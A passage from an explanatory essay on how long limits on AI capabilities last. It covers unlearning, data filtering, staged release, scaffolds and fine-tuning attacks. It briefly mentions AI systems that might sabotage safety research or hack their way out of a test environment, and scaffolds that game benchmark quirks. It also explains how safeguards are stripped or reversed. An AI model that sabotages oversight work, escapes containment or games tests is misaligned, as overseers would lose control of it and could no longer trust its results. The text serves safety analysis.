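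Defenders answer that depending on institutions is normal. Carlsmith says human society relies heavily on controlling the options and incentives of people whose aims are imperfect. Hosting also works well with removable knowledge, since the provider only has to guard the full version and can release the one with the knowledge removed.

### The cost of undoing a limit

To show that a limit lasts, its defenders have to compare two costs:

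$$R = \frac{\text{cost of undoing the limit}}{\text{cost of building the capability afresh}}$$

If $R$ is close to 1, the limited system gives an attacker almost no head start. Google DeepMind proposed this test for unlearning, and it works for the other proposals too.

Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia model on biology until it was as good at the subject as a model without any limit. This took 92 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 13 million for a model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method. A model trained on strictly filtered data needed about as many tokens as the Wikipedia model, so the deleted knowledge was roughly as hard to restore as knowledge the model had never had. If learning biology "afresh" means learning it after training on strictly filtered data, $R$ is about 1.

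A person who wants a dangerous model can start from the public version, which has already learned English and some chemistry, the expensive part of training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of further training. That is an impressive result for a safeguard, but it is only about a twentieth of one per cent of the 550 billion tokens used to train them. The tests stopped there, so the models might resist more, but the training needed to undo the filtering could still be far less than the original training.

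Limits are more likely to last when someone who wants the missing capability would save little by starting from the limited system. Narrow services and Scientist AI fit this condition less well, because writing a program that connects services or acts on predictions looks far cheaper than training a general agent. If the model is hosted, that person would have to steal the weights or persuade the provider to change its policy, and the difficulty of doing either has little to do with the cost of training.

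## The case for limits that only delay

A limit that someone could undo cheaply may still hold for a year or two, and some people think the delay is worth having even if the limit is sure to fail. They want a period in which only a few organisations have the restricted capability, so that everyone else can prepare before it spreads.

### How a capability spreads

Some delay occurs even without deliberate limits, because the first system to have a capability costs far more than later ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. Let $i$ be the money a developer spends on computing power for training, and $p$ the performance of the resulting system. Then

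$$p = f_a(f_h(i)),$$

where $f_h$ gives the number of calculations the money buys and $f_a$ gives the performance those calculations produce. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get more efficient, so both functions rise over time. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and five dollars in 2021.

A given level of AI performance costs less each year, so more people can afford to reproduce a capability (the access effect). The same money also buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders usually reach new capabilities first and have moved on to stronger ones by the time others catch up (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period". Keeping algorithms secret lengthens this period, and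 publishing a model's weights ends it at once.

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of target for governments. To find out how close the best systems are to human-level ability, a government can watch the few developers with the largest computing clusters. To stop novices from engineering smallpox, it has to restrict a fixed level of capability that more people can afford every year. Toner compares the second task to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of it. Real nuclear controls have been at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, and even so they have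 taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Toner therefore opposes any attempt to stop the spread indefinitely but welcomes delay. She calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare for it. This buffer grows if the capability spreads later or if people see it coming earlier. Keeping new models private and limiting their capabilities both help delay the spread. Trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons help people see the threat earlier.

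### What people can do with the time

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. They trace a chain of events from a harmful use of AI, through the first harm, to the wider damage, and look for ways to interrupt it. In one of their examples, a criminal uses a model to write phishing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its files. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, so that the criminal has trouble reaching them. It can train staff to recognise such emails and let only a few people open sensitive files. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, which makes whatever the criminal steals less useful.

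Much of this work doesn't involve AI. Toner's suggestions for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains. She offers them as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in biosecurity. Screening shows why a temporary limit might be enough. If suppliers refuse to make dangerous sequences, a person who has learned from an AI system how to assemble a virus still lacks the materials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes measures that keep essential services running during an attack, which would reduce the damage even if screening failed.

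Adaptation could eventually make a limit unnecessary, which would end the burden on legitimate users that Bernardi and colleagues count among the main drawbacks of restricting capabilities. For example, if other protections were in place, a developer could restore a model's knowledge of virology with less risk.

### When a delay is long enough

A limit helps if the preparation it allows takes less time than the limit lasts, and if someone actually prepares. Let $L$ be the time from a clear forecast of the capability until it is widely available, $P$ the time that preparation takes, and $s$ the time people waste before they start. They finish in time if

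$$s + P < L.$$

If nobody ever starts, $s$ is infinite and no temporary limit is long enough.

Suppose water companies learn that in 24 months anyone will be able to run a model that finds flaws in their control software, and that replacing the software takes 18 months. Companies that start within six months will finish in time. Those that wait a year will be six months late, and a limit that delays the model by another year would save them. But it would do much less for companies that were going to finish anyway, and nothing for companies that never start. An extra delay of $D$ therefore matters most when

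$$L \leq s + P < L + D.$$

Real preparation is less all-or-nothing than this, since replacing half of the vulnerable software is better than replacing none.

$P$ is often long. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. They expect responding to AI to be harder in some ways, because the technology changes quickly and its role in a harm may be hard to trace. Even when experts agree on a remedy, the public may not have heard of it, the responsible institutions may lack money or skill, and governments may fail to coordinate. Toner thinks preparation could fail if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic disruption and international conflict.

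For some capabilities, no preparation may be adequate. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model for predicting protein behaviour might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. A delay would then postpone the harm without reducing it, unless people found another defence, such as control of laboratory materials. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of restricting such capabilities early.

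### Whether one success leads to the next

Toner limits her argument to misuse. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Carlsmith addresses the second problem in his report on power-seeking AI. A safety strategy that works only on weak systems may become obsolete, so he asks whether success at one level of capability can lead to a different strategy that works at higher levels.

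A developer might, for example, rely mainly on a research system's poor hacking ability to keep it inside its test environment. That protection will fail once a later system is good enough at hacking to escape. The delay will still have been useful if the developer has meanwhile used the system to develop secure software and reliable ways of checking a stronger system's behaviour. If the developer has only used it to increase sales, it will have the same plan for the next system and less reason to expect that plan to work.

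Carlsmith's main example is to use limited systems for safety research, and he warns that this might fail. When asked how to make stronger systems safe, the limited ones may not have an adequate plan either. The developer might then build a more capable system, ask again, get no adequate plan, and repeat this until it builds a system it can't keep safe. Unlike stockpiling masks, solving an open research problem has no foreseeable end and may never happen. This makes $P$ very hard to estimate, and the case for delay weaker than it is for defences people already know how to build.

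Carlsmith's later essay *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" in which systems are capable enough to help greatly with safety research but not capable enough to overpower people. He thinks developers might aim to slow down at that point, but he doubts the opportunity would last long. Researchers could also fail to get good safety work from the systems or fail to recognise it, and the systems might sabotage the work.

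Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that how fast capabilities advance still matters when AI systems do most of the safety work, because that work still takes time. A developer ahead of its competitors can use its lead to work on safety without falling behind, but only for as long as the lead lasts.

### False confidence

A limit that works well may persuade people that they don't need to prepare. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares this to China's experience with Covid-19. After severe lockdowns, China kept the virus largely under control for about two years. But its vaccines were weaker than Western mRNA vaccines, and too few elderly people took them. When the government dropped its "zero Covid" policy, a wave of deaths followed.

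Ee and Kraprayoon conclude that limits can still be useful, but need a plan for using the time. For computer security, they want governments to choose which organisations need help first, pay for tools that those organisations can use, and send engineers to install them. This is a fair reply, since China could have vaccinated more people while infections were low. Still, a sense of urgency is hard to maintain when nothing bad is happening. Developers can help by reporting what their unrestricted models can do, so that the public doesn't judge the danger by the limited version. But outsiders may have trouble checking these reports, because the restriction also keeps them from testing the unrestricted version.

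### Sudden release

Holding a capability back can also make its eventual arrival more disruptive. People who encounter improvements one at a time can adjust to each before the next, but a limit may cause several to accumulate and arrive together. Carlsmith calls this build-up an "overhang" and counts it among the ways restraint can do harm.

The damage depends on how fast people can respond. Ee and Kraprayoon note that Covid-19 overwhelmed hospitals because patients arrived faster than staff could treat them, and they expect something similar with software flaws. If a team can repair 100 flaws a month and a model reveals 100 a month, the team keeps up. If a year's worth appears on one day, 1,100 of the 1,200 flaws remain after a month, and attackers can exploit them.

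The usual reply is to lift the limit gradually. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer gives more and more people access to a system and watches how they use it. Early users can reveal problems while the system still has few users. This should prevent much of the shock, but only if the developer controls the release. A thief won't follow the developer's schedule, and neither will a competitor who publishes the weights of a similar model. The longer a developer improves a model while withholding its tools, the more the system will gain when somebody connects them.

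### Defenders without the capability

A limit holds back defenders as well as attackers. If a public model can't find software flaws, a hospital can't use it to repair its own systems, so $P$ may grow along with $L$. Advocates of delay answer that developers should give defenders the full version first. In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, giving a small group of organisations access to Mythos, then its most capable model for computer security.

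Pilz and colleagues think the leaders' advantage could help, because a stronger model may find and repair flaws before weaker ones can exploit them. Leaders can also run more copies than an attacker can afford. But a careless repair can do damage of its own. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

Access also tends to go to the organisations that need it least. The first members of Glasswing were mostly large American firms, while many hospitals, water companies and port authorities lack the staff to use such a model safely. Attackers have stronger incentives to automate than defenders and face fewer obstacles, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Early access will therefore probably shorten preparation greatly for a large software company but much less for a small hospital, unless someone also gives the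 hospital engineers and money.

### Rivals who do not wait

One developer's limit stops protecting anyone once another developer offers the same capability without that limit. Just Security reports that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched leading American models within months, partly by training on those models' outputs. It says restricting Mythos may slow this but won't prevent it. At least one group also gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

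Advocates of delay can accept all this, because their argument only needs the limit to last as long as the preparation takes. That requirement means a developer can't choose $L$ by itself. Pilz and colleagues expect a joint pause to work only while few organisations have the capability, because as costs fall, more organisations gain it and would also have to agree.

Carlsmith questions the assumption that rivals will always rush. He imagines a country that puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligent AI first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To complete the example, count extinction as 0, a world order led by the country itself as 1, and one led by its rival as $v$, where $v$ is between 0 and 1. If the rival rushes, the country should rush too, because being first is worth 0.5 and being second only $0.4v$. If the rival waits, rushing is still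 worth 0.5. Suppose the order that follows when both wait is worth the average of the other two. Waiting is then worth

$$0.9 \times \frac{1 + v}{2},$$

which is more than 0.5 whenever $v$ is above about 0.11. A country that dislikes its rival's order, but doesn't think it nearly as bad as extinction, should therefore wait as long as its rival does.

This makes cooperation easier than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. But the example concerns countries racing to build superintelligence, and a company deciding whether to add web access to a coding assistant faces no comparable danger from its own success. Cooperation also depends on both sides believing the risk is real. A government that considers it imaginary may rush even if its rival waits, and the rival's restraint will then only give that government time to catch up.

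## What tools and scaffolds add to an unchanged model

People can often get past a model's capability limit by changing only the program around it. Anyone who can send text to the model can do this, including customers without access to its weights. A developer who wants a limit to hold for two years therefore has to account for the scaffolds that other people will write in that time.

### How a scaffold works

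A language model turns one piece of text into another and stops. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that this suits few tasks that have several parts or require trial and error or memory. A scaffold gets around this by calling the model many times. Suppose someone asks an agent what a 1995 salary of £20,000 would be worth today.

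1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, which consist of the question, a list of tools and the format for requesting one.
2. The model acts by writing a request, such as a search for consumer prices since 1995.
3. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text, so that the model can observe what its action produced.
4. The scaffold records the request and the results, perhaps with some notes the model has written, so that the next call will include them.
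5. The scaffold calls the model again with the longer text. This time the model might request a calculator. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or uses up its allowance of steps.

The weights stay the same throughout. At step five, the model can use what happened at step two only because the scaffold put it back into the model's input. A simple loop of this kind is called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. Other scaffolds use one call to the model to write a plan, another to carry it out and a third to check the answer. AutoGPT, a popular program from 2023, had GPT-4 write its own list of sub-tasks, put them in order, save them and work through them.

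A tool gives a model something it lacks for a particular step. Search supplies facts that were missing from the training data, a calculator does reliable arithmetic, and a code interpreter shows whether a program runs. Tools can also let a model act on the physical world. Davidson and colleagues describe a chemistry agent that connected several copies of GPT-4 to the web and to a liquid-handling robot. Given an instruction as short as "Synthesize Ibuprofen", it could look up the task, work out a procedure, and write the robot's code and directions for human helpers.

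A model has to use its tools well to benefit from them. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use five tools, got much better at factual questions and arithmetic. It also had a translation tool, but its translations did not improve significantly.

### Converting gains into training compute

It is hard to compare these improvements with one another, because ten more points on a mathematics test and ten more on a general knowledge quiz are different achievements. Davidson and colleagues convert them all into a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have given the same improvement. They start with a model trained on an amount of compute $C$ and measure its performance on a test. They add the enhancement and measure the new performance, $p^*$. Then they estimate $C'$, the compute needed to train a model that reaches $p^*$ without the enhancement.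 The gain is

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

With its tools, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, even though its original training took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ calculations and GPT-3's took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$, roughly 20 times as many. On those tests, the gain from tools was therefore equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. On translation there was no gain. Teaching the model to use its tools took about 0.1% of its original training compute.

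Davidson and colleagues examined fourteen enhancements in detail. Most improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Any fine-tuning they needed usually cost less than 1% of the original training. The computing power used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated 50 million dollars, so few organisations could afford to train a bigger model than the best ones, but many could afford to enhance an existing one. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest that developers leave a safety margin when judging whether a model is safe to release.

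Some of these enhancements, such as Toolformer, changed the weights slightly, but the next two did not. Asking a model to reason step by step improved its results on two arithmetic tests as much as using about nine times the training compute would have. On a test of symbolic reasoning, the gain was equivalent to more than 67 times the compute, and on several other tests it was smaller. A scaffold called LATS, which tries several actions at each step and learns from the paths that fail, let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 at short programming problems, although GPT-4 was trained with roughly ten times as much compute.

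LATS also needed about 80 times as much compute as a single answer from GPT-3.5. It replaced some training compute with extra compute on every task. That is impractical for a company with millions of customers but worthwhile for someone who needs a dangerous answer only once.

The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the papers they relied on may have used tests that favoured the enhancement. They often had to compare models from different families. When they had too few results for a direct comparison, they assumed that performance rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute. This method gave a gain of 1.2 million for one mathematics model, and they concede that some of these figures seem implausible.

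A compute-equivalent gain can also be large because extra training hardly improves scores on the test. If doubling the compute adds only half a point, an enhancement that adds five points equals ten doublings, or a gain of 1,024. The measure also fails when the model cannot do the task at all without tools. No amount of extra training text would have let GPT-4 move liquids between test tubes, so the chemistry agent's gain cannot be calculated, even though it exceeded its model's limits more clearly than Toolformer did.

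### Five models in three scaffolds

A direct experiment avoids some of these problems. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave five models the same 139 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each model attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished.

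One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. Another had a planner, an actor that used the tools, and a rater that could send the work back. The last made the model write a complete plan before it used any tools. The table shows the share of correct answers on the harder questions, counting unfinished runs as wrong.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% |
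| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

In these figures, Opus's score varied by 14 points depending on the scaffold. Starace gives more prominence to a 28-point difference, which excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. The fault affected only Anthropic's models, and almost all the spoiled runs were in the two scaffolds with a planner. The 14-point figure counts those runs as wrong, which makes these scaffolds look worse than they were. But excluding the runs may make the scaffolds look too good, because the fault arose in runs long enough for the software to trim their history, and long runs probably involve harder questions. The true difference may well lie between 14 and 28 points.

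The ReAct scaffold also had different tools. It had a web browser but no text editor, while the others had a search tool and an editor, so its lower scores may be partly due to its tools and not only its loop. Readers who only want to know whether an unchanged model can do more don't need to separate the two effects.

The scaffolds with a planner shared the same tools, so comparing them shows how much the loop alone can matter. For Opus, the difference on the harder questions was one to four points, too small to distinguish from zero. Gemini did 11 points better when it planned everything first. Haiku did 20 to 26 points worse that way, depending on whether the spoiled runs are counted. So a developer who tests a model in one good scaffold can't assume it would do about as well in the others.

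Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, in which case the problem might fade as models improved. With the spoiled runs excluded, this held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It did not hold on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. This may be because a strong model has little left to gain on easy questions but plenty on hard ones. Greater capability doesn't always bring greater sensitivity to the scaffold either, since GPT-5.5 had a gap of only six points on the harder questions.

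### What a scaffold throws away

A scaffold can also hold a model back. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, and its score compares a model's moves with those of human players. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 98.6% in another with its reasoning time set to the maximum in both, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The first score was its best in that scaffold, but in the second it reached 99.9% at a lower setting.

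The model played the same games with both scaffolds. The standard one, which ARC Prize uses to compare developers fairly, carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The other uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the official scaffold lowered the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move, the scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and short notes. Once the text exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also began to drop the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with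 a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in better scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found a difference in the same direction.

Keeping the history seems to have mattered more than thinking for longer. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's scaffold with its reasoning set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the standard scaffold.

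OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so its scaffold probably restored something Astra relied on rather than adding a new skill. The effect on a capability limit is much the same, because if a developer released and tested a model without this short-term memory, the results would greatly understate what the model could do once somebody changed the settings. OpenAI could decline to offer the setting, since Astra is a hosted model and customers never see its private reasoning, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot withhold it from users.

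### Elicitation and expansion

None of these scores shows whether a scaffold made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do some of the time (elicitation) or able to do tasks it could not do before, however often it tried (expansion). Only expansion would strongly support the claim that every limit is temporary.

Researchers separate the two by letting a system try each task many times. The measure pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For example, one system might always solve the same 40 tasks out of 100 and never solve the rest, while another has a one-in-four chance on each of 80 tasks and no chance on the other 20. With one attempt per task, the first system scores 40% and the second averages 20%. With 20 attempts, the first still scores 40%, but the second averages almost 80%.

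To estimate pass@k, researchers run every task $n$ times and count the successes $c_i$ on each task $i$. If they then picked $k$ of those attempts at random, the chance that all of them were failures would be

$$q_i = \binom{n-c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The estimate of pass@k is 1 minus the average of $q_i$ over all tasks. If a system succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts at a task, the chance that a random 5 of those attempts include at least one success is $1 - 56/252$, or 78%.

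*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on scaffolds that a stronger model had improved. Claude Opus 5 read the records of earlier attempts and repeatedly rewrote the scaffold's code, while the tested model's weights stayed fixed. The paper compared the rewritten scaffold with the original and with a stronger reference, either a larger model in the original scaffold or the same model with more time to reason.

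On LawBench, which in the version tested asks a model to predict the criminal charges in a case, an optimised scaffold put a small model ahead of a larger one only when few attempts were allowed. With one attempt, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B was right 19% of the time in its original scaffold and 44% in the optimised one. GPT-OSS-120B, about six times its size, was right 28% of the time in the original scaffold. The larger model took the lead at 11 attempts. At 64 attempts, it had solved 60% of the cases in the original scaffold, and the small model had solved 56% in the optimised one.

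With 64 attempts, the small model solved 53% of cases in its original scaffold, so the optimised scaffold's advantage fell from 25 points at one attempt to 3 at 64. In the optimised scaffold, the model solved 49 of the 53 cases it could solve before, plus 7 new ones. Greater reliability on those 49 cases accounts for 21 of the 25 points, so most of the gain came from eliciting abilities the model already had, and a little came from expanding them.

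The results were also weaker on hard tasks. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several encyclopedia articles, the best scaffolds brought Qwen3-8B level with the larger Qwen3-32B overall. But on the hard questions, the smaller model solved 71% within 128 attempts with its original scaffold and 71% to 73% with the optimised ones, while the larger model solved 78%. Kim and colleagues then optimised a scaffold with more emphasis on hard questions. With this scaffold, the smaller model succeeded more often on the first attempt, but the share it solved within 128 attempts stayed at 73%.

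Results were more mixed on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated phone and computer applications. Optimised scaffolds raised the share of hard tasks that GPT-OSS-120B solved within 128 attempts from 83% to between 89% and 92%. The same model reached 92% in its original scaffold when it had more time to reason, so the gain may not be a genuine expansion of what it can solve. No optimised scaffold beat the stronger reference on the hard tasks in either test.

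### One question, 128 attempts

One HotpotQA question shows how expansion can happen. To answer it, the model had to find an article about George Litto, in connection with the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold searched once, read the results, and then searched again with essentially the same query. It never found the article in 128 attempts, and the model reported that the film's producer was not mentioned. The optimised scaffold used its second search to look up the connecting subject that the first had identified. It found the article on 125 attempts and gave the right answer on 122.

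Failing all 128 attempts doesn't quite prove that a task is impossible, because a system with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all 128 about 28% of the time. In this case, though, the model clearly failed because the article never entered the text. Once the article was there, the model could read it and answer correctly. Better use of the search tool it already had gave it access to the information.

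Kim and colleagues suggest that scaffolds did better on HotpotQA and AppWorld than on LawBench because an agent that can search or act sees different evidence depending on what it does, and a better scaffold leads it to better evidence. A LawBench case gives the model a fixed text to interpret.

The line between elicitation and expansion also depends on how long a task is. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right half the time will almost never finish, succeeding about once in a million attempts. If a scaffold raises that rate to 90% per step, the model will finish 12% of the time. This would count as elicitation to someone who tested the individual steps, but as expansion to someone who tested the whole task. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and the agent can't recover from errors, but it shows why modest improvements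 in reliability could matter a great deal for long projects.

If a scaffold adds only reliability, its importance depends on whether the user can recognise a success. A hacker can run 64 attempts at an exploit and keep the one that works, so a better scaffold may only save time. A person following a laboratory procedure can't check it as easily. A correct procedure that comes up once in 20 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell it from the other 19.

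### Scaffolds that fit the test

Some reported gains have little to do with the model. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, examined scaffolds that AI systems had optimised for particular tests. They divided each gain $\Delta S$ into three parts:

$$\Delta S = O + T + G.$$

$T$ is what the original scaffold gains when given as much computing power as the new one. $O$ is what the new scaffold loses when someone disables the parts that exploit quirks of the test. $G$ is the remaining gain, which is an upper limit on the general improvement.

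In the 21 cases with a clear gain, shortcuts accounted for 54% of it on average and extra computing for 14%. The most extreme examples came from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents find and move objects. One scaffold, paired with a model of only 0.8 billion weights, scored 100% on the tasks used to develop it. Its code contained a table of where objects usually are and fixed recipes for each kind of task, and it never called the language model. The scaffold was in effect a new program, written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who can obtain such a program for a dangerous task does not need the limited model.

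Scaffolds for SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, relied much less on shortcuts. One added 33 points to a model's score, and Ding and colleagues could attribute only 6% of that gain to extra computing and none to shortcuts. But even when these factors explain little of a gain, it may not carry over to new tasks. Two of the SWE-bench scaffolds with no detected shortcuts did worse than the originals on tasks not used in their development.

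Kim and colleagues scored their scaffolds on separate tasks, which guards against memorised answers, but they saw gains disappear on new subjects. Their scaffold for LawBench and two other tests let the model give several answers in some cases, because a defendant can face several charges. When they used it to sort messages to a bank, the model sometimes gave two labels where only one could be right. After 64 attempts, its success rate on these tasks was 11 points lower than with the plain scaffold. Improving a scaffold for a dangerous skill would probably require practice tasks in that skill and a way to score them. Both are much easier to arrange for finding software flaws than for growing viruses.

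### Which limits give way

A company can withhold tools only if it sells a finished product, because customers with direct access to the model can connect it to whatever they like. Withholding particular tools also achieves little if the agent can write and run its own code. When ARC Prize tested Astra in a third scaffold that allowed this, the model built new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. But it could not have created an internet connection by writing code, so blocking network access is a stronger limit than withholding software the agent could write itself.

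A scaffold can supply knowledge that a model lacks if it can find the information through search and the model can use it. O'Brien and colleagues' results showed that this is a serious weakness in data filtering. Only the provider of a hosted model can screen the text that reaches it, so data filtering protects an open-weight model best against knowledge that is hard to find.

Scaffolds help less when the model lacks the skill a task requires. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, models had to identify the starting substances of a chemical reaction from its product. GPT-OSS-20B solved 28 of 100 such problems within 64 attempts in its original scaffold and 32 in the optimised one. It failed the other 68 on every attempt, even though the optimised scaffold supplied relevant solved examples. The larger GPT-OSS-120B solved only 35.

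The models in that experiment were small, and Astra's results suggest that scaffolds may add more to the strongest models. Still, a scaffold can only combine what the model can do at each step with what its tools provide. If a task requires a step that neither the model nor its tools can perform, the user needs a tool that can perform it or a model with different weights.

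## What fine-tuning restores

When neither a tool nor a scaffold can supply a missing ability, someone who can fine-tune the model may still be able to add it. How much fine-tuning this takes depends on whether the limit comes from a refusal safeguard, unlearning or data filtering.

Researchers compare such limits by their tamper resistance, which is how much further training it takes to undo them. They usually start with two models that differ only in the limit, then fine-tune the limited one and test it at intervals until it catches up. If $\ell_t$ is its error after $t$ tokens of fine-tuning, and $\ell^*$ is the error of the model without the limit, then the tamper resistance in tokens is

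$$T = \min\{t : \ell_t \le \ell^*\}.$$

Some studies instead count calculations or training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). The result depends on the attack and on which test measures the error. A better attack might need less training, so a measured $T$ is more likely to overstate a limit's protection than to understate it.

Refusal safeguards on open-weight models are very easy to tamper with. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a May 2026 Financial Times investigation published in The Irish Times, reports that, according to the maker of one publicly available tool, people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded a total of 13 million times.

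### Why unlearning tends to hide knowledge

Unlearning is more ambitious than refusal, because the developer wants the knowledge gone. But the usual way of specifying the task doesn't require that. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, describe a developer who looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$F(\theta) - \gamma D(\theta).$$

$F$ measures how badly the model predicts the unwanted text. $D$ measures how far its answers on other text have moved from the original model's, and $\gamma$ sets how much $D$ counts. Both terms depend only on the model's outputs, so a change that leaves the knowledge in the weights but keeps it out of the outputs can score as well as one that erases it. It may even score better, since erasing knowledge that other abilities rely on would disturb more of the model's answers.

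McKinney and colleagues' own method estimates which changes to a model's weights would leave its other answers unchanged, then adjusts the weights in those directions in a few large steps. They applied it to an open-weight model with 7 billion weights. The model's score on multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons fell from 64% to 30%, where guessing would give 25%, while its score on general knowledge fell only from 58% to 57%.

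Judging by those scores, the knowledge was nearly gone, but 200 steps of fine-tuning restored nearly all of it. For two older unlearning methods, it came back even when the fine-tuning text was unrelated to the subject. Such text can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The new method resisted fine-tuning on unrelated text better than the older ones did, but not fine-tuning on text about neighbouring subjects.

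Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, list similar results from other studies, including several that recovered supposedly forgotten material with harmless data and one that needed only a single step of fine-tuning. They also looked for changes inside the models by comparing how strongly a text on the unwanted subject would push each weight during training, before and after unlearning. If a method had reorganised what the model knew about the subject, this pattern of sensitivity should have changed.

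Three of the 12 methods tried on one model changed the pattern by less than 0.1%, and the model predicted the unwanted text about as well as before. RMU, the standard method that Shilov and colleagues used for comparison, changed it by 7%, but also changed the pattern by 6% for related material that the developer wanted to keep. Ataee and Triantafillou warn that even a large change doesn't prove removal. RMU is an example, because it was one of the two older methods whose effects were reversed by fine-tuning on unrelated text.

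A model that never learned something also behaves differently from one that has unlearned it. In another of McKinney and colleagues' tests, models learned facts about invented authors and then had to forget some of those facts. One of the authors, Hina Ameen, writes about geology. When asked for her genre, a model trained without those facts guessed horror, while the unlearned model produced a string of fragments of her name. Yet the unlearned model did very well on a statistical comparison with the other model, scoring 0.87 where 1 is a perfect match. A developer who relied on that score would miss the damage around her name, which anyone talking to the model could recognize as a sign of tampering.

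### What filtering changes

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had no hidden knowledge of dangerous biology to recover, and fine-tuning them on unrelated text did not change their scores on the subject. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, the best of the methods the researchers had applied to a finished model.

Training on relevant biology is a harder test. The filtered models withstood about 10,000 steps of it, or 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the methods applied after training could withstand. The filtering was crude. The stricter version discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the main training documents.

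Even so, O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps very many. Anyone with the chips, software and skill to run 100 steps can probably run thousands, because continuing takes few extra resources. The researchers tried to strengthen the limit by also training models on documents containing false biology. This made the models slightly slower to learn real biology, but it often raised their scores before any attack, perhaps because they still learned from the false documents how biology questions tend to work.

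Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. Two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and their models were sometimes more vulnerable to hostile prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the result depends on whether the target is knowledge or a tendency. A precise fact about a virus appears in few documents, so a model that isn't trained on them can't state it. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from almost anywhere in its training data. If they are right, filtering can limit a system's capabilities but is a poor way to control how it tends to behave.

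### Undoing a filter for under 80 dollars

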